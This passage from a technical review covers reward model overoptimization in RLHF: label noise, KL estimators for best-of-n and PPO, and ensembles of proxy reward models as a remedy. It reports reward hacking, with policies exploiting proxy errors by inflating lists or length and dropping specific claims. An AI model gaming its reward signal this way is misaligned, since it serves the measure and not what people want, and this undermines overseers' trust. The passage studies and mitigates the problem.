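where K is the KL distance that the policy may use and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The same limit holds for clean and noisy labels. They also prove that noisy comparisons can achieve this kind of growth, by having every response in a set compared with every other. Each response's share of wins then averages out the noise. In their experiments each response appeared in just one pair, so the network had to do the averaging by learning what similar responses have in common.

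With noisy labels, the peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the 0.6B proxy, this formula explained 95% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99% for clean labels, although growth in proportion to log M fit the noisy results equally well. Growth is slow under either formula. Raising M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

The trend held even though a third of the labels changed, probably because most of the changes fell on close pairs, where the wrong response is only slightly worse. The same number of uniform flips would have reversed many clear choices as well. Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak, so their formula doesn't describe how far the gold score falls after it.

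*PORT* compares the two kinds of noise, testing each at 40%, on a dataset of conversations about harmful requests. It adjusts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a proxy reward model. Ordinary DPO did equally badly under both kinds, with 38% of its responses rated safe. The methods designed to withstand noise did worse when the labels of close pairs were flipped most often. The share of safe responses fell from 53% to 49% for PORT's method, and by 3 and 4 percentage points for two competing methods.

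A test with uniform flips can therefore make a remedy look better than it would under more realistic noise. Coste and colleagues tested their ensembles only with uniform flips. However, the comparison in *PORT* involves no proxy reward models, so it gives a reason to repeat their test with sampled labels but doesn't show how that test would turn out.

### Disagreements that are not mistakes

Dubois and colleagues used random flips to imitate a single annotator's inconsistency and the 13 annotators to imitate differences between people. In two of their GPT-4 prompts, for example, they explicitly asked for long or short responses. Annotators in the pool tended to agree with others built on the same language model. Coste and colleagues use flips alone to represent disagreement between people, which leaves out this pattern.

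Suppose 75% of workers always prefer an answer with a bulleted list and 25% always prefer plain paragraphs. If a different worker labels each pair, the labels split 75 to 25, just as they would if everyone preferred lists and 25% of the labels were flipped. A proxy trained on either set would learn the same preference for lists. A single high gold score for a policy that always writes lists is accurate if everyone prefers lists, but if the workers disagree, it doesn't show that a quarter of readers dislike the format.

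Real disagreement also varies with the subject. People may divide almost evenly over whether an answer should be formal or chatty, but agree almost completely that a sum is wrong. Flipping labels uniformly at random gives both questions the same 25% error rate. Compared with human labels, this makes plain mistakes harder for a proxy to recognize and makes matters of taste look more settled than they are. Collecting more labels would average out the random flips, but the workers would still disagree.

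## Measuring overoptimization, and what the curves showed

An overoptimization curve plots the gold score against the policy's KL distance from its starting point. Coste and colleagues draw the proxy score on the same chart, so a reader can see where the two scores diverge. They determine the KL distance differently for best-of-n sampling (BoN) than for PPO.

### Best-of-n curves from one pool of responses

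For BoN, the KL distance follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, suppose the proxy ranks a response above a share u of everything the policy might write to a prompt. The best of n samples is n·u^(n−1) times as likely to be that response as a single sample is. The formula is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses. A response at the top becomes n times as likely, which gives log n, and the second term corrects for selected responses that rank slightly below the top.

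Ten samples give 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and the largest run, with n = 12,500, gives 8.4. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so one more would increase the compute from 700 GPU hours to about 1,900.

The formula is exact only if the policy never writes the same response twice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of reward model ensembles, treats it as an upper bound. If a policy answers "pentagon" every time, choosing the best of a thousand answers changes nothing, and the true KL distance is zero. The BoN axis therefore overstates the distance on prompts with only a few likely answers.

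The simplest way to find the gold score at each n would be to draw n new responses, let the proxy choose one and score it with the gold model. This wastes most of the responses. Coste and colleagues instead reuse one pool of N responses per prompt, with an estimator that OpenAI's WebGPT project had used earlier. It gives the average gold score of the proxy's choice over every possible group of n responses from the pool. With the responses sorted from worst to best by proxy score, the one in position i wins a group only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Its weight is therefore

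C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

With four responses and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The worst response wins none of them, the next wins one, the next two and the best three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose that the gold scores, in the same order, are 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.4, so the proxy overrates its favorite. The estimates are then:

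| n | Weights, from worst to best | Estimated gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |

Four responses are enough to produce a small overoptimization curve. The estimator is unbiased at every n, but it becomes noisier as n approaches the pool size, N. The team released a pool of 12,600 responses per prompt, and at n = 12,500 the response with the highest proxy score has 99% of the weight. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends on about one response per prompt, and it is smooth only because it averages over many prompts.

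### The KL distance in PPO

A PPO curve follows one policy through training, which lasts 3,000 steps in most runs. No formula gives the policy's KL distance from the initial policy, so the researchers estimate it from sampled responses. The obvious estimate is the average of L, the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the trained and initial policies. This is unbiased, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it varies a lot between samples and can be negative, which a true KL distance never is.

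Coste and colleagues instead use half the average of L². *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes this estimator as good but biased. The bias is small only near the starting point. *The Chimera Estimator* (Yoshihara, 2026) explains that the expression matches the KL distance to second order when the two distributions are close.

The bias can be large when the policy is far from its starting point. If L covers whole responses and follows a normal distribution, a true distance of K nats gives an estimate of K + K²/2. The estimate would be 0.105 for a policy at 0.1 nats, but about 44 for one at 8.4 nats, where the BoN axis ends. For any distribution of L, the average of L² is at least the square of its average, so the estimate is at least K²/2. Coste and colleagues cut most of their PPO charts off at 150, which would then correspond to a true distance of at most about 17 nats.

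The paper's formula doesn't specify whether L covers a whole response or a single token. If the team squared the log ratio for each token and added the results, the limit of 17 nats doesn't apply. The sum would be close to the true distance as long as each token's probability had changed only a little, so a reading of 150 could mean roughly 150 nats.

In either case, equal numbers on the PPO and BoN axes don't represent equal amounts of optimization. Coste and colleagues point out that the scales differ because of both how KL is calculated and the algorithms themselves. Gao and colleagues had found that, even with exact distances, PPO uses far more KL than BoN for the same improvement.

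Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that a policy in a single PPO run may pass a given KL distance without having reached the highest reward possible at that distance. A curve from one run can therefore lie below the best available trade-off between reward and KL distance. To avoid this, they trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty, roughly until it stopped improving, and plotted one point for each.

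### What single proxies showed

Coste and colleagues reproduced the main trends that Gao and colleagues had found. In BoN with noisy labels, larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. In PPO with 44M proxies, overoptimization worsened as training continued. They call the reproduction qualitative, so it supports the direction of the trends rather than the constants in Gao and colleagues' fitted curves.

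Validation loss also did not predict which proxies would be overoptimized in these runs. Coste and colleagues trained five 44M proxies on the same clean labels with different random seeds, and the proxies' validation losses differed only slightly. In BoN, the proxy with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. Five proxies are too few to rule out a weak relationship. But someone training on human labels has a validation loss and no gold score, so these results give them little help in choosing a proxy that won't be overoptimized.

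Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem with human labels. They trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, and within each group the standard deviation in accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds usually gave the highest score to different responses from the same set of 16, for both Reddit summaries and assistant replies.

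### Three ways to combine five proxies

If nobody can tell in advance which proxy will fail, one option is to train several and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues usually trained five, varying only the random seed, which also sets the order of the training examples. They compared three ways to turn the five scores into one reward:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst-case optimization:** the lowest score.
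- **Uncertainty-weighted optimization:** the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five proxies score a sound response 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a bad response 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 4.1, with the last proxy badly overrating it. The bad response has the higher mean, 1.3 to 1.0, but the sound one has the higher minimum, 0.9 to 0.5. The variance is 0.004 for the sound response and about 1.96 for the bad one. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, gives the sound response about 1.0 and the bad one about 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the bad response still scores higher, 1.1 to 1.0.

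Averaging five proxies reduces one proxy's error to a fifth of its size, but a policy can still exploit a large enough error. Worst-case optimization is safe as long as at least one proxy does not overrate the response, but a single proxy that scores a good response too low can lower its reward.

The last two methods also require the proxies' scores to have the same zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not ensure. If one proxy scored every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, it would always give the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two responses' scores in each pair toward zero.

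### How much the ensembles helped

In best-of-n sampling with 44M-parameter proxy reward models, all three ensemble methods ended with higher gold scores than single proxies did on average. The paper's results section reports a gain of about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, while its abstract gives a maximum of 70%. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, but mean optimization did when the labels were noisy.

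These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be a 21% gain. Win rates avoid this problem. For each prompt, Coste and colleagues compared the gold score of the ensemble's answer with that of each single proxy's answer, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Proxies and labels | Method | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
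|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M, clean | BoN | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| 44M, clean | PPO | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| 44M, 25% flipped | BoN | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 44M, 25% flipped | PPO | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 7M, 25% flipped | BoN | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 7M, 25% flipped | PPO | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 1.3B, 25% flipped | BoN | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 1.3B, 25% flipped | PPO | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

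The 75% gain corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. In that test, mean optimization won almost as often as the two conservative methods, even though its gold score had passed its peak. Most of the benefit there came from using five proxies, and the conservative methods added little. They helped more in PPO, especially with the 7M proxies, where mean optimization was barely better than a single proxy. The PPO win rates have standard deviations of about three points, so they don't show whether worst-case or uncertainty-weighted optimization did better.

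Without a KL penalty, both conservative methods reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold score. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse. For a response with a log ratio of 20, the smaller penalty subtracts 0.2 points of reward, while the larger one subtracts 4 and so also discourages many useful changes.

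The variance among the proxies helps explain why the methods differed. During PPO with noisy labels, this variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% under uncertainty weighting with λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean had moved toward responses on which the proxies disagreed.

Ensembles kept their advantage when 35% of the labels were flipped, and when the proxies were trained on more or less data. Four proxies did clearly better than three, but a fifth usually added little. Coste and colleagues also extended some noisy PPO runs to 10,000 steps with a penalty of 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best, and the researchers concluded that ensembles make early stopping unnecessary. That conclusion depends on the penalty. For their main PPO comparison, they had chosen the penalties by final gold score, which a developer working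 with human labels could not do.

The printed answers illustrate the lower scores of single proxies. When asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, the PPO policy trained on a single proxy repeatedly called the cloud the future of technology until its answer broke off mid-sentence. BoN answers were shorter, since BoN only selects from what the initial policy writes. Coste and colleagues judge the answers from the conservative methods to be strong, but some repetition remains. The uncertainty-weighted PPO policy compared the cloud to a library, then wrote four times that users can "access the data quickly and easily".

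### Errors that all the proxies share

An ensemble can only correct errors on which its members differ. If each proxy's error has a shared part and an independent part, the error of the average of k proxies has the variance

Var(shared) + Var(independent)/k

If the shared and independent parts of the proxies' error each have a variance of 1, averaging five proxies lowers the total variance from 2 to 1.2, and averaging more can't lower it below 1. The variance penalty doesn't help with the shared part, because that part is the same in every proxy. Using the lowest score doesn't help either when every proxy scores the response too high.

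Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to test how much it matters whether the members of an ensemble share one pretrained model, as those of Coste and colleagues did. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. They could then compare ensembles from a single pretraining run with ensembles from different runs. They evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

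Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries with the largest proxies, the response chosen by a single proxy beat one from the initial policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble built from one pretrained model and 90% for an ensemble built from five, both using the mean score. The method of combining scores generally made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse than the alternatives.

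In reinforcement learning, the T5 judge's score still fell in some runs while the proxy reward rose. This was most common with single proxies, but it also happened in many runs with ensembles built from one pretrained model. With ensembles of separately pretrained members, it happened only with the smallest proxies. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2 model prompted to compare answers, showed more of this decline. The T5 judge was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, so it probably shared some of their errors.

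Several of these errors are easy to see in the text. When the policy trained on preferences for helpful answers, the share of its answers with lists rose to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but became shorter and dropped numbers when it was for factual accuracy, since a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong. In each case, the separately pretrained ensembles made the same errors as their members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about close choices, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are far from the training data.

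These findings only partly contradict those of Coste and colleagues. Both studies found that ensembles improve on single proxies, and both saw PPO overoptimize ensembles when little kept the policy near its starting point. Coste and colleagues' claim that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization holds for BoN up to 8.4 nats, and for PPO with a suitable KL penalty. Their synthetic setup may also favor ensembles. If the proxies copied a preference for lists from the gold model, it would count as correct, and random label flips don't teach the proxies any consistent error.

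Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation ensembles need, since five full proxies have to score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that share one network between several output layers, or average the weights of several reward models into one. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles built from small add-on weight matrices (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in their output layers. These designs reduce computation partly by sharing more of the network, which may also make members share more errors.

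### Retraining the proxies as the policy changes

Coste and colleagues collected labels once and kept the proxies fixed. They left open whether ensembles would help as much if researchers periodically labeled new responses and retrained the proxies. Robert Kirk, one of the co-authors, later studied this kind of retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, written with Lorenz Wolf and Mirco Musolesi.

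The researchers ran four rounds with the same gold model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model labeled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 PPO steps against it. The proxies therefore learned from responses that earlier optimization had produced. Most configurations used eight random seeds.

Overoptimization shrank over the rounds but did not disappear. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances when each new policy started from the original fine-tuned model. Most methods gained little after the third round. The best results came from training each proxy on all the pairs collected so far, which meant four times as much data by the end. The extra data can't explain the whole improvement, because proxies trained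 on only the latest 1,000 pairs also did much better than those in the first round.

Restarting from the original model each time was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous policy instead, an overoptimized policy often failed to recover even with a better proxy, partly because its answers had become less varied, which gave PPO less to learn from.

The researchers also looked beyond the average gold score by rescaling the proxy and gold scores and comparing their whole distributions. They measured the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round, the discrepancy began to rise again at high KL distances. Two reward models can therefore have similar average scores but disagree about the responses with extreme scores, which matter most to further optimization.

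The ensembles in this study combined proxies from successive rounds, each trained on different data. With 70M proxies, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the newest proxy alone. With 160M proxies, using either the average or the lowest score improved results substantially, and by the fourth round both methods came close to a single proxy trained on all the data. Coste and colleagues' ensembles combined proxies trained on the same data with different seeds. The study did not test whether those ensembles would keep their advantage under retraining.
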